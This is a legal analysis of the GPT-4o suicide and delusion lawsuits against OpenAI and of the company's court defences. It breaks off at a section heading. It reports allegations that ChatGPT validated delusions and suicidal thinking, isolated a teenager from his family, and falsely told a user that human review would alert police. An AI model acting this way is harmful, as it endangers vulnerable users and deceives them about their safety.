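# How OpenAI responded to the GPT-4o suicide and delusion lawsuits, in court and in ChatGPT

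## What did the lawsuits say GPT-4o had done?

The GPT-4o lawsuits are civil cases against OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, over suicides and mental health crises among its users. Matthew and Maria Raine, of California, filed the first on 26 August 2025 after the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Seven more followed on 6 November 2025. Relatives of people who had died by suicide filed four of these, and people who had lived through delusions filed the other three. The plaintiffs in all eight cases blame GPT-4o, the model that produced ChatGPT's replies. Others sued over the winter, and on 3 February 2026 a San Francisco judge approved coordinating twelve California cases in one proceeding, in the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026).

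OpenAI denies liability. While fighting the cases, it changed how ChatGPT treats teenagers and people in distress, and on 13 February 2026 it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

Most details of the conversations come from complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. A complaint gives one side's account before a judge or jury has weighed any evidence, and the plaintiffs' lawyers chose which messages to quote.

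### GPT-4o and sycophancy

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. It is a large language model, a program that writes by predicting what text comes next, and it could also work with images and sound. Users knew it for its warm, agreeable manner.

That manner can turn into sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user when it should not. A sycophantic model may confirm a mistaken belief because the user holds it, or praise a plan it should warn against. Training is part of the cause. Developers score a model's replies and adjust the model to produce more of what scores well. People tend to like agreement, so a score based on what people like can reward flattery.

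In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that it later admitted was "noticeably more sycophantic". It said it had rolled the update back after users complained that the model flattered them and, in some cases, encouraged harmful or delusional ideas. Lawyers for Allan Brooks, one of the November plaintiffs, quote the company's explanation in Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025). OpenAI said it had added a reward signal, a score used in training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This weakened the main signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

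The plaintiffs' strongest claim is that GPT-4o was sycophantic, because OpenAI acknowledged the sycophancy and traced it to a training decision. But the April update cannot support the lawsuits on its own. Adam Raine was discussing suicide with ChatGPT months before the update, and Brooks's delusions began in May 2025, after OpenAI had withdrawn it. The plaintiffs therefore target GPT-4o's ordinary design and treat the update as an extreme case of it.

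### The Raine case

Adam Raine started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. His parents say in Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2025) that he first asked about geometry and chemistry, then about his hobbies, and by late autumn was discussing loneliness and anxiety. In December he wrote that he found the thought of suicide calming. The Raines allege that from January 2025 ChatGPT gave him detailed information about methods, sometimes alongside crisis resources. In March he uploaded photographs of injuries from an attempt. They say ChatGPT recognised a medical emergency but continued the conversation. He died on 11 April 2025.

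Much of the complaint alleges that ChatGPT isolated Adam. When he wrote that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, ChatGPT replied that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see". When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plan where someone might find it and stop him, ChatGPT asked him not to. Five days before he died, it offered to draft a note to his parents.

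The Raines also argue that OpenAI had the means to notice that Adam was suicidal. Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times, Fortune (2025) reported, and OpenAI's systems found 377 messages that met its definition of self-harm content. No system ended a conversation or alerted anyone. The parents contrast this with ChatGPT's refusal to provide the full text of copyrighted books. The comparison shows that OpenAI could build firm refusals when it chose to, but it is weaker evidence that a refusal would have protected Adam, because breaking off contact with a suicidal teenager carries risks that declining to print a book does not.

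The Raines also allege that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a defendant himself, brought the launch forward to beat a Google announcement by one day, and that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week. They cite OpenAI's later safety report on GPT-5, from August 2025, in which GPT-4o scored 100 per cent on self-harm instructions in tests that asked one question at a time, but 73.5 per cent in tests that ran over several turns of conversation. The Raines infer that OpenAI had checked GPT-4o almost entirely with single questions, the setting least like Adam's months of chat. OpenAI's internal test records would be better evidence on that point than the published scores.

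The case was the first of its kind against OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). A family had brought a similar suit against another chatbot company, Character.AI, in autumn 2024. The judge in that case let most of the claims proceed and rejected the argument that the First Amendment, the US guarantee of free speech, protected the chatbot's output.

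### From recklessness to intent

On 22 October 2025 the Raines filed a new version of their lawsuit, Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*. Its main addition is an allegation that OpenAI twice loosened its written rules for ChatGPT on self-harm. The Raines allege that in May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI replaced an instruction to refuse with an instruction to stay in the conversation, and that it loosened the rules again in February 2025, two months before Adam's death.

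The family's side then links the second change to Adam's use of the product. In *Raine v. OpenAI (2025)*, a news alert about the amended complaint, it says he had a few dozen chats a day in January, 1.6 per cent of them containing self-harm language. By April, it says, he had 300 a day, 17 per cent of them containing such language. This increase fits the theory that the new rules made matters worse, but it would also fit a teenager whose condition was worsening for other reasons and who wrote about it more. Ostrovsky (2025), in *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims*, pointed out, however, that the February version still instructed the assistant not to encourage or enable self-harm.

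The family's lawyers said the amendment changed the case from one about reckless indifference to one about intentional misconduct. They had first accused OpenAI of rushing a dangerous product to market without enough care, and now accused it of removing a safeguard whose purpose it knew in order to keep people talking. Ostrovsky reported that the change could raise the damages, and that the lawyers would have to prove OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them.

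The move is a smaller legal change than it sounds. Both versions of the complaint contain the same seven claims, and the August version already accused OpenAI of "conscious disregard" for safety and asked for punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. The Raines gained dated company documents that they can present as evidence of decisions, whereas before they could point mostly to omissions. The documents show that the wording changed but not why, and the family still needs evidence from inside the company to prove the alleged motive of engagement.

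### The seven suits of November 2025

The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed the November suits together. The table is based on their announcement, Tech Justice Law Project (2025), and their later petition to have one judge handle the cases.

| Plaintiff | User and age | Harm alleged | Superior Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deaths** | | | |
| Christopher and Alicia Shamblin | Zane Shamblin, 23 | Suicide | Los Angeles |
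| Cedric Lacey | Amaurie Lacey, 17 | Suicide | San Francisco |
| Karen Enneking | Joshua Enneking, 26 | Suicide | San Francisco |
| Jennifer Fox | Joe Ceccanti, 48 | Suicide | Los Angeles |
| **Delusions and injury** | | | |
| Allan Brooks | Himself, 48 | Delusions; damage to career, finances and reputation | Los Angeles |
| Hannah Madden | Herself, 32 | Delusions and suicidal thoughts | Los Angeles |
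| Jacob Irwin | Himself, 30 | Delusions and suicidal thoughts; 63 days in psychiatric hospitals | San Francisco |

The petition gives Enneking's age as both 32 and 26. The announcement gives it as 26, and 32 is Madden's age, so 32 looks like a copying error.

In the four death cases, the families allege that ChatGPT caused or deepened suicidal thinking as well as delusions. Enneking's mother also alleges that ChatGPT falsely told her son that OpenAI would pass a chat describing an imminent suicide plan to the police, according to Tech Justice Law's *Enneking v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*. On the day he died, in August 2025, he spent hours giving ChatGPT such details. Nobody came, and his lawyers say the human review ChatGPT had described did not exist. If the chat records bear this out, he relied on a false statement about a safety system while he was in danger.

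The survivors' cases centre on delusion rather than suicide, and test whether a chatbot can make a previously healthy adult lose touch with reality. Brooks, a recruiter from Ontario with no history of mental illness, asked ChatGPT in May 2025 to explain the number pi. The exchange grew into a supposed new branch of mathematics, which ChatGPT named "chronoarithmics" and said could break the encryption that protects payments. Brooks asked more than 50 times whether any of it was real. When he asked if he sounded delusional, ChatGPT's answer began "Not even remotely crazy". He spent over 300 hours on ChatGPT in 21 days and used it to help write warnings to the US National Security Agency and the Canadian police. He stopped believing in his discoveries after describing them to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which put the chance that they were true near zero.

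Steven Adler, an independent investigator, ran OpenAI's own safety classifiers, which label text by type, over one of Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT. They flagged 83 per cent of more than 200 ChatGPT messages for excessive validation and about 86 per cent for unwavering agreement. Adler noted that the rates varied between conversations, so the figures describe a bad conversation and not GPT-4o in general. They do suggest that OpenAI had a tool that could detect the pattern. Brooks also wrote to OpenAI. After several automated replies, a support agent answered that his experience showed "a critical failure in the safeguards we aim to implement".

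Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), filed on Irwin's behalf, describes a similar case. Irwin worked in cybersecurity in Wisconsin, is on the autism spectrum, and had used ChatGPT for coding for about two years. In spring 2025, some months after a breakup, he came to believe he had discovered a way to travel faster than light, and ChatGPT assured him the theory held up. At the peak, he sent 1,460 messages in 48 hours. His mother took him to an emergency room on 26 May, and by his lawyers' count he spent 63 days in psychiatric care between then and late August.

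His lawyers call the condition "AI-related delusional disorder", a new term. A psychiatrist who saw Irwin in June gave an established diagnosis and a likely cause: "Brief Psychotic Disorder, likely driven by AI and chatbot interactions". This is the closest the published allegations come to medical evidence of causation, though it is one doctor's opinion and the complaint includes no response from OpenAI's experts. Irwin's mother asked OpenAI in July to help pay for his recovery. She alleges that the company negotiated with her for six weeks and cared mainly about studying her son to improve its models.

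### The five features under attack

The eight cases involve people with little in common, but the lawyers object to the same five features of GPT-4o in every suit.

The first is memory, which let ChatGPT save details from one conversation and use them in later ones. OpenAI turned it on by default, presented it as a convenience, and extended it in April 2025. Irwin's saved memories recorded his weight loss, his breakup and his supposed breakthroughs, and his lawyers argue that ChatGPT used them to flatter him more precisely.

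The next feature is a humanlike manner, including phrases such as "I understand" and "I'm here for you", which can lead a user to mistake generated text for care. The plaintiffs say sycophancy did the most direct damage, because ChatGPT approved of delusions and suicidal thoughts that it should have challenged. They also object to prompts that keep the user talking, such as a follow-up question at the end of a reply. Even the answer about pi ended with an offer of a diagram. The last feature is constant availability. ChatGPT replied to all 1,460 of Irwin's messages, when a friend would have stopped answering and perhaps called someone.

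None of these five features is sinister on its own, and a student revising for an exam may be glad of them all. The plaintiffs' argument depends on the combination and on why OpenAI chose it, which they say was to create dependence and lengthen sessions. They can use the chat logs to show what the features did to a particular person, but they need OpenAI's internal documents and witnesses to show what the company intended.

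### What the legal claims mean

The central claim is design defect, meaning that the product was unsafe as designed. In the strict liability form of this claim, the plaintiff does not have to show that anyone was careless. According to the Raines' lawyers, California law treats a product as defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use, or if the danger in its design outweighs the benefits. The Raines plead both grounds. They argue that no ordinary consumer expects a chatbot to become a child's confidant and then discuss methods of suicide with him, and that a safer design was available because ChatGPT had once refused such conversations.

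All this assumes that ChatGPT is legally a product. Courts developed strict liability largely around physical goods, and Edelson PC hedges by calling GPT-4o a "mass-market product and/or product-like software". *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), a bulletin from the law firm McGuireWoods that uses the Shamblin case as its example, describes these theories as new and advises technology developers to watch how courts receive them.

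Failure to warn is a separate product liability claim that the maker did not tell users about a danger it knew about or could have known about at the time. The plaintiffs say OpenAI gave no warning that people might become dependent on ChatGPT. The Raines add that OpenAI did not disclose until the day they sued that its safeguards weakened in long conversations.

Negligence claims also concern design and warnings, but they depend on whether the company acted with reasonable care rather than on the product itself. The allegedly rushed week of testing matters most here. A plaintiff can still win on negligence even if a court rejects the strict liability claim on the ground that software is not a product.

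The unfair competition claim rests on a California statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Through it the Raines seek the return of Adam's subscription fees and court orders to change how ChatGPT operates. Wrongful death compensates relatives for their own loss, such as a child's companionship. Beside it the Raines bring a survival action, which lets them pursue the claims that Adam could have brought had he lived. (The November petition lists wrongful death for Madden and Irwin too, evidently by mistake, since both are alive.)

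For the injuries and deaths, the plaintiffs must also prove causation, meaning that the defect or carelessness was a substantial factor in what happened. That will be harder in some cases than in others. Brooks and Irwin report no earlier psychiatric history, but Adam Raine told ChatGPT, in a message his parents' lawyers quote, that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. An earlier vulnerability does not defeat the claim, because a substantial factor need not be the only one, but it gives the two sides more to dispute.

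The four November death cases also draw on criminal law. California's Penal Code makes it a felony when a person "deliberately aids, advises, or encourages another to commit suicide". The families use this statute through a doctrine called negligence per se, under which breaking a safety law can count as proof of carelessness. Zane Shamblin's parents also invoke the manslaughter statute, and Tech Justice Law describes them as the first plaintiffs to accuse OpenAI and Altman of that crime. The suits are civil, so a win would bring damages, not a prison sentence. The Raines also cite the assisted-suicide statute, but only in their unfair competition claim, as an example of an unlawful business practice.

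The word "deliberately" makes that statute difficult for the families to use, because a language model cannot be the person who acted. They have to find the deliberate act in choices that people at OpenAI made about the model's design, testing or rules. The rule changes described in the amended Raine complaint are the most concrete candidates so far, so they are useful to the November plaintiffs as well as to the Raines.

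## How did OpenAI defend itself in its first court answer?

OpenAI filed its answer to the Raines' lawsuit in San Francisco Superior Court on 25 November 2025. In an answer, a defendant formally admits or denies the complaint's claims and lists affirmative defences, which are reasons for not being liable, or for being less liable, even if the alleged facts are true. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam Raine's death. It said he had misused the product and broken its terms of use, and it invoked Section 230, the US statute that shields online services from liability for content provided by others.

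The answer was not yet on the court's website when the first news reports appeared, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause*, so most accounts repeat passages quoted by NBC News and Bloomberg. OpenAI gave the chat transcripts to the court under seal. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), posted the same day, the company explained that it wanted to limit the sensitive evidence it cited in public, and said the Raines had quoted "selective portions" of Adam's chats "that require more context".

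### Why OpenAI did not ask for dismissal first

In California, a defendant can respond to a complaint with a demurrer, arguing that the complaint is legally insufficient even if its facts are true. A successful demurrer ends all or part of a case before the two sides exchange evidence. But the judge considers little beyond the complaint, so OpenAI would have had to argue from the messages the Raines' lawyers had selected. Its main point was that the rest of the chat history changes how those messages should be read, which it could show only with evidence. This is probably why OpenAI filed an answer instead of a demurrer, though it did not discuss the choice in its statement.

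A demurrer based on Section 230 was also unlikely to succeed. Before OpenAI filed its answer, Jacobs wrote in *When the Algorithm Speaks for Itself* (an analysis researched with help from OpenAI's GPT-5) that he found it difficult to imagine any court dismissing the case at that stage. A judge would first have to know whether a language model creates text or only reworks what other people wrote, which Jacobs expected to require evidence about training data, system design and internal safety rules. By answering, OpenAI could plead Section 230 as a defence and leave the ruling on it for later.

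In exchange, OpenAI gave up the chance to have the case dismissed early. The case could move to discovery, when each side must hand over documents, and the Raines could seek the company's internal records.

In September 2026, OpenAI instead asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a lawsuit over the mass shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. Whether a company owes such a duty is largely a question of law, which a judge can decide from the complaint. The Raine case depends much more on what ChatGPT and one teenager wrote to each other.

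### The general denial

OpenAI and Sam Altman entered a general denial, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide*. California lets a defendant deny a whole complaint in one sentence, unless the plaintiff has sworn to its contents. Such a denial requires the Raines to prove every part of their case, but does not show which messages or decisions the company disputes.

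For its affirmative defences, OpenAI itself has to prove that Adam misused ChatGPT, that other people were at fault or that a contract limits what it owes. Particle.news also lists lack of causation among the defences, but the Raines have to prove causation, so OpenAI wins on that issue if the jury is unpersuaded.

Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, said OpenAI had "abjectly" ignored the "damning facts" in the complaint. According to Davies in *OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused teenager’s suicide, claims 16-year-old misused chatbot*, Edelson cited the allegedly rushed testing of GPT-4o and the two changes to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published document on how its models should behave. He also said that ChatGPT had steered Adam away from telling his parents about his suicidal thoughts and had helped him plan his death. Procedurally, this criticism is a little unfair, because a general denial covers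 those allegations and a defendant does not have to explain itself on each one. But OpenAI chose to go into detail about Adam, and said its response included "difficult facts about Adam's mental health and life circumstances". A jury is likely to want the same level of detail about the company's decisions.

### Causation

OpenAI's lawyers wrote that a full reading of the chats shows Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT". They relied largely on what he told the chatbot, according to Carrier Management (2025), which republished Bloomberg's report. He wrote that he had shown risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he first used ChatGPT. In the weeks and days before he died, he wrote that he had repeatedly reached out to people, including some he trusted, and that they had ignored him. OpenAI also said he was taking medication that may have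 worsened his suicidal thoughts, according to The Shib Daily's *OpenAI Says Teen Bypassed ChatGPT Safety Before Fatal Suicide Case*.

These messages are good evidence that Adam was suicidal before he started using ChatGPT. They are weaker evidence that other people failed him, since they give only his view at a time of great distress. Such messages can also help his parents' case. After an attempt in March, Adam told ChatGPT that he had tried to get his mother to notice and that she had said nothing. ChatGPT replied, in part, "You're not invisible to me", according to Tuquero (2025), who covered the case for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. OpenAI can present that exchange as a sign that the people around Adam had missed his distress, while his parents can argue that ChatGPT should have urged him to tell his mother plainly and instead offered itself in her place.

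Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts do not defeat the claim if ChatGPT was still a substantial factor in his death. Jacobs expected OpenAI to make a second argument, that suicide is an intervening cause, meaning an independent human act that breaks the causal link between a company's mistake and the harm. Drug and firearm makers have used this argument, but Jacobs thought it might work less well for a chatbot because it responds quickly and directly to what the user writes.

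In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court set different rules for negligent and intentional wrongs. If a defendant was only negligent, the court treated a suicide as an independent act unless the person could no longer control the impulse. If the defendant meant to cause serious mental distress, it was enough that the distress was a substantial factor in the suicide. This gives the Raines a further reason to allege intentional misconduct, as they did in October 2025. But their theory does not fit the rule neatly, because they accuse OpenAI of knowingly removing a safeguard to keep people talking, which is different from wanting to cause distress. It is also unclear how a court would apply a rule about negligence to a strict liability claim.

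The family's lawyers focus on Adam's last hours. Eli Wade-Scott, a colleague of Edelson's, told Tuquero that ChatGPT was the last thing Adam talked to and that it gave him instructions and "a last pep talk". Wade-Scott said he did not think OpenAI could get away from that. Edelson said OpenAI and Altman had "no explanation for the last hours of Adam's life". Timing alone does not prove causation, but the content of those messages might. If ChatGPT supplied information Adam then used, or responded to his doubts with encouragement, the family can point to a specific contribution as well as months of unhealthy companionship.

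The Raines argue that a safer ChatGPT would have refused these conversations, as it once did, so the jury will have to consider what would have happened to Adam if it had. OpenAI can argue that he would have found the same information elsewhere and had one fewer source of crisis referrals, while the family can argue that he would have had to turn to a person. Neither side can prove this directly, and psychiatrists will probably disagree about it in court. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article on the University of Minnesota's law journals site, predicts that causation will decide the negligence and wrongful death claims in such cases, and that the outcomes will depend heavily on the facts. Causation is therefore OpenAI's most serious defence, but the company will struggle to win on it before trial.

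### The dispute over "more than 100 times"

In the best-known line of its answer, OpenAI said ChatGPT directed Adam to "crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times". Other people have counted different things in the same chats.

| What they counted | Number | Where the count comes from |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's referrals to crisis resources or trusted people | More than 100 | OpenAI's answer |
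| ChatGPT's suicide hotline alerts, December to April | 74 | The Washington Post's analysis |
| ChatGPT's mentions of the method Adam used, December to April | 243 | The Washington Post's analysis |
| ChatGPT's mentions of suicide | 1,275 | The Raines' complaint |
| Adam's mentions of suicide | 213 | The Raines' complaint |
| Messages that OpenAI's systems flagged for self-harm | 377 | The Raines' complaint |

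The Washington Post published its analysis in December 2025. The family's lawyers had given the newspaper Adam's account data, according to Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT Right Before Ending His Own Life*. Although the data came from one side, OpenAI has the same transcripts and can challenge the count.

The figures of 74 and "more than 100" can both be right. Storyboard18 describes the 74 as alerts that told Adam to contact the national crisis line, while OpenAI's total also includes suggestions that he talk to someone he trusted. OpenAI may also have counted over a longer period. Adam's father's account supports OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT referred Adam to help many times. When he read the chats after his son's death, he saw messages encouraging Adam to contact a help line "again and again", according to a New York Times report in the AI Incident Database.

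The family's case rests on what ChatGPT wrote besides the hotline alerts. By the Post's count, it mentioned the method more than three times for every alert, and Storyboard18 reports that ChatGPT brought it up far more often than Adam did. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a children's online safety nonprofit, told Tuquero that mentioning a hotline while continuing to chat "doesn't interrupt harmful engagement and overdependence".

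On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline when someone first mentioned suicide, but after many messages "might eventually offer an answer that goes against our safeguards" (quoted in Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces wrongful death suit over teen's suicide after ChatGPT conversations*, 2025). A product with that weakness could refer a user to help a hundred times and still give the dangerous answer later, so the total number of referrals is little help to a jury deciding whether the design was defective.

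The referrals could even help the Raines, because each one suggests that ChatGPT had detected signs of danger. OpenAI would struggle to argue that nobody could have recognised the risk, and the Raines can ask why OpenAI programmed nothing stronger than another referral.

Referrals also don't answer the failure-to-warn claim. The Raines say OpenAI should have disclosed that a user may become dependent on ChatGPT and that its safeguards may weaken the longer he uses it. A hotline message directs a user to help without warning him or his parents of either danger.

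The family's totals also have weaknesses. The count of 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT may include messages that discouraged it or named a suicide hotline, and some mentions of the method may have come in similar messages. A more useful analysis would examine what ChatGPT wrote after each referral and whether referrals became more frequent as Adam's messages became more alarming. The lawyers can do this with the full transcripts.

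### Misuse and the terms of use

OpenAI attributed Adam's death at least partly to the way he had used ChatGPT, which it called improper, unauthorised and unforeseeable, according to Davies. It said he had broken three rules: users under 18 needed a parent's permission, nobody could use ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, and nobody could bypass its safety measures.

To establish misuse as a complete defence to product liability under California's standard jury instruction, OpenAI would have to prove that Adam used ChatGPT in a way so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it, and that this use should count as the sole cause of his death. Proving that he broke the company's rules would not be enough. A ladder maker, for example, would have a stronger defence if someone used the ladder as a bridge between two roofs than if someone stood on the top step, which makers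 know people do.

There is strong evidence that OpenAI expected people to talk to ChatGPT about suicide. Tuquero reports that OpenAI said it had trained its models since early 2023 to steer people who showed signs of wanting to hurt themselves towards help. The Model Spec had instructions for such conversations. In a report on GPT-4o, OpenAI had warned that users "might form social relationships with the AI, reducing their need for human interaction". In October 2025, it estimated that about 0.15 per cent of its more than 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The estimate came after Adam's death, so it does not prove what the company knew at the time, but it suggests that his use of ChatGPT was far from extraordinary.

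Jacobs describes a narrower version of the defence, in which a company that markets a chatbot for information or entertainment might have no duty to protect people who use it in place of a counsellor. He thinks a jury should decide whether such use was foreseeable. OpenAI's marketing may not support this defence, since the company promoted GPT-4o for its "more natural human-computer interaction" and, after Adam's death, compared GPT-5 to "a helpful friend".

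The allegation that Adam bypassed safety measures is more useful to OpenAI. If he deliberately misled ChatGPT to get information it would otherwise have withheld, a jury may find him partly responsible. But OpenAI wrote a rule against bypassing because it expected users to try. The jury would also need to learn from the chats whether Adam found his own way past the safeguards or ChatGPT suggested it, and how difficult they were to bypass.

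Read literally, the ban on using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm makes a suicidal person's messages a breach of contract when he most needs help. Yet OpenAI instructed the model to stay in those conversations. Edelson said OpenAI was blaming Adam for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act", and on this point his criticism is hard to answer.

### Does the contract bind a 16-year-old?

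OpenAI's argument about parental permission raises a further problem, because the Raines could try to cancel any agreement that Adam made with OpenAI. California's Family Code generally allows minors to disaffirm, or cancel, a contract while they are under 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards. If a minor dies in that period, the heirs or the personal representative can do so. The Raines also have a wrongful death claim for their own loss, and they did not accept the terms for themselves when Adam opened an account.

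OpenAI can reply that it does not need an enforceable contract to argue that Adam used ChatGPT without authorisation, because it can present the terms as evidence of how it meant people to use the product. That is a reasonable point, but it also matters what the company did to enforce the rule. Until September 2025, five months after Adam died, it relied on a condition in the terms that a parent might never see. It then introduced parental controls, which link a parent's account to a teenager's.

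The answer also cited the terms to limit what OpenAI might owe. Malik, in *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*, reports a clause that makes use of ChatGPT "at your sole risk", and Particle.news mentions another that tells users not to rely on its output as a sole source of truth. Even an adult would have good grounds to resist the "sole risk" clause after a serious injury. California law does not let a company contract out of liability for fraud, wilful injury or gross negligence. When the state's Supreme Court established strict product liability in 1963, it also refused to let manufacturers define the scope of their own responsibility for defective products. The clause is therefore among the weakest defences in the answer, at least against the main claims. The warning about relying on output is no stronger, because the Raines do not complain that ChatGPT gave Adam false information.

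OpenAI's terms also contain an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Enforcing it would involve the same difficulty with a minor's contract, and applying it to the Raines' own claims would also depend on whether parents are bound by a clause their child accepted.

### Comparative fault

OpenAI also raised comparative fault, Particle.news reports, and this defence may be worth more to the company than the others. It allows a jury that finds OpenAI liable to divide responsibility for the death in percentages and reduce the damages to match. California courts allow this in strict liability cases as well as in negligence cases.

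The company would have to prove that someone else was at fault and that this fault contributed to Adam's death. It could blame Adam himself for disregarding the referrals and breaking the rules. But a California jury generally holds a minor only to the standard of a reasonably careful child of the same age, intelligence and experience. The jury may also be reluctant to blame a teenager for failing to act on advice that he needed precisely because he was suicidal.

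OpenAI could also point to the people who, by Adam's account, ignored his cries for help, which could reduce the damages it owes. In California, a defendant generally pays only its own percentage of losses that have no fixed price, such as the loss of a child's companionship. These losses often account for most of the damages when a child dies. If a jury put 40 per cent of the fault on OpenAI and the rest on others, the company would owe 40 per cent of the damages for these losses.

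To get there, its lawyers might have to tell a jury that Adam's parents share the blame for his death. Edelson has already accused OpenAI of trying "to find fault in everyone else", and jurors may agree with him. The family can also argue that the parents can hardly be blamed for what they missed, because ChatGPT helped keep it from them. It advised Adam against leaving a sign that someone at home might find.

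### Section 230

OpenAI contended that Section 230 barred the family's claims, as IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine* reports. Congress passed the law in 1996 to protect websites from lawsuits over what their users posted. Under it, nobody may treat an online service as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". Jacobs describes an early case, *Zeran v. America Online*, in which a federal appeals court held that AOL was not liable for defamatory messages an anonymous user posted.

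To use the defence, OpenAI must show that it provides an online service, that the Raines want to hold it liable as a publisher or speaker, and that the harmful information came from someone else. It can easily show the first, but the last is the main obstacle because ChatGPT wrote the replies.

Jacobs sets out how OpenAI might get around this. A language model learns statistical patterns from text written by millions of people and uses them to predict the next words. OpenAI could say that those people provided the information and that ChatGPT, like a search engine, only processed and reformulated it. The plaintiffs would respond that a search engine returns passages someone else wrote, while ChatGPT composes new sentences.

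The plaintiffs have the stronger argument on Section 230. The statute treats anyone responsible even "in part" for creating or developing information as its provider, and OpenAI built the system that composed the replies. ChatGPT, not an author in its training data, told Adam that his brother had met only the version of him that Adam let him see. OpenAI might have a stronger defense for factual information about methods, which other people had published first, but that would protect it against only part of the complaint. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the Daily Journal that Section 230 does not apply because OpenAI "is the publisher of ChatGPT output".

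The Raines have also framed their claims to avoid Section 230. They accuse OpenAI of designing a product badly and failing to warn about it, and Jacobs notes that these are duties of engineering and warning rather than of editing. Even if a court accepted the comparison with a search engine, it could still find that a claim about ChatGPT's memory or its rules for self-harm does not treat OpenAI as a publisher. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that plaintiffs have had success with this approach in lawsuits over social media addiction, and considers the Section 230 defence highly unlikely to succeed for AI companies. OpenAI could fairly object that the design matters only because of the words that resulted, but the court would then still have to decide who produced those words.

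### Free speech and the Garcia ruling

A Section 230 defence is in some tension with another argument available to AI companies, that the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes. For Section 230 to apply, the words must come from someone other than OpenAI. The First Amendment argument requires them to be protected expression, either because they are the company's own speech or because users have a right to receive them. OpenAI could still raise both, because a defendant may plead inconsistent defences.

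Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told the Daily Journal that the First Amendment might play a significant role in the Raine case. He said courts had not tested how it applied to AI output, but if it did apply, it could protect these conversations "just like it's protected to publish a book about suicide".

The closest ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the Florida case over a 14-year-old boy who died after talking to a chatbot on Character.AI. The company asked the court to dismiss the suit on free speech grounds, comparing it to failed lawsuits over music, films and video games, including one over Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution". Judge Anne Conway refused in May 2025. She accepted that the company could assert its users' First Amendment rights, but wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech".

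The ruling is of limited help to the Raines. Conway decided only that the company had not yet persuaded her that a chatbot's output is speech. A California court also does not have to follow her, because she is a federal trial judge in Florida.

The Osbourne case, on the other hand, is a California precedent. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a state appeals court held that the First Amendment barred a claim by the parents of a 19-year-old who killed himself after listening to Osbourne's records. OpenAI could rely on that decision if a court accepts that ChatGPT's replies are speech. But Osbourne recorded his songs for the public and knew nothing about that listener, while ChatGPT wrote its messages for Adam alone, after he had told it he was suicidal, and adapted them to what he said. This is a strong reason to treat the cases differently even if both involve speech.

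Meetali Jain, a lawyer in both the Raine and Garcia cases, told the Daily Journal that machines should not receive legal protections that people do not have. If a person had coached Adam in the same way, she suggested, nobody would think they were exempt from liability. Courts have not settled the issue. In October 2026, the widow of a man killed in the Florida State University shooting was still arguing that OpenAI could not use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

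### Is ChatGPT a product?

*Garcia* may help the Raines more on product liability. Conway treated Character.AI's chatbot as a product for claims about its design features, according to the National Law Review. OpenAI has taken the opposite position in the coordinated California cases, calling ChatGPT a "software based service". Strict liability applies to products but not to services, and *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* notes that courts have typically treated software as a service.

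The National Law Review says OpenAI's description would be "dispositive" if a court agreed with it. This overstates its effect, because the Raines' negligence claims would survive.

Developers also object to the design claims on the grounds that even the people who build a language model often cannot trace a particular reply to specific programming, so it can be hard for a plaintiff to identify the defect or describe a safer alternative. But the Raines point to decisions that OpenAI's staff made and recorded, above all the change from refusing conversations about self-harm to staying in them, so they do not need to explain every sentence ChatGPT wrote to Adam. They can cite the older rule as a safer alternative that OpenAI had already used, though they still have to prove that it would have made a difference to Adam.

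## How did OpenAI conduct the cases after that, and what have courts decided?

The main rulings so far concern where and when the cases should proceed, not whether OpenAI is liable. In February 2026, a California judge grouped twelve lawsuits, as OpenAI had wanted. In April, a federal judge rejected OpenAI's request to halt a related case. Over the same months, OpenAI published statements about how it meant to behave in court, and the Raines' lawyers accused it of harassing the family.

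### The public statements

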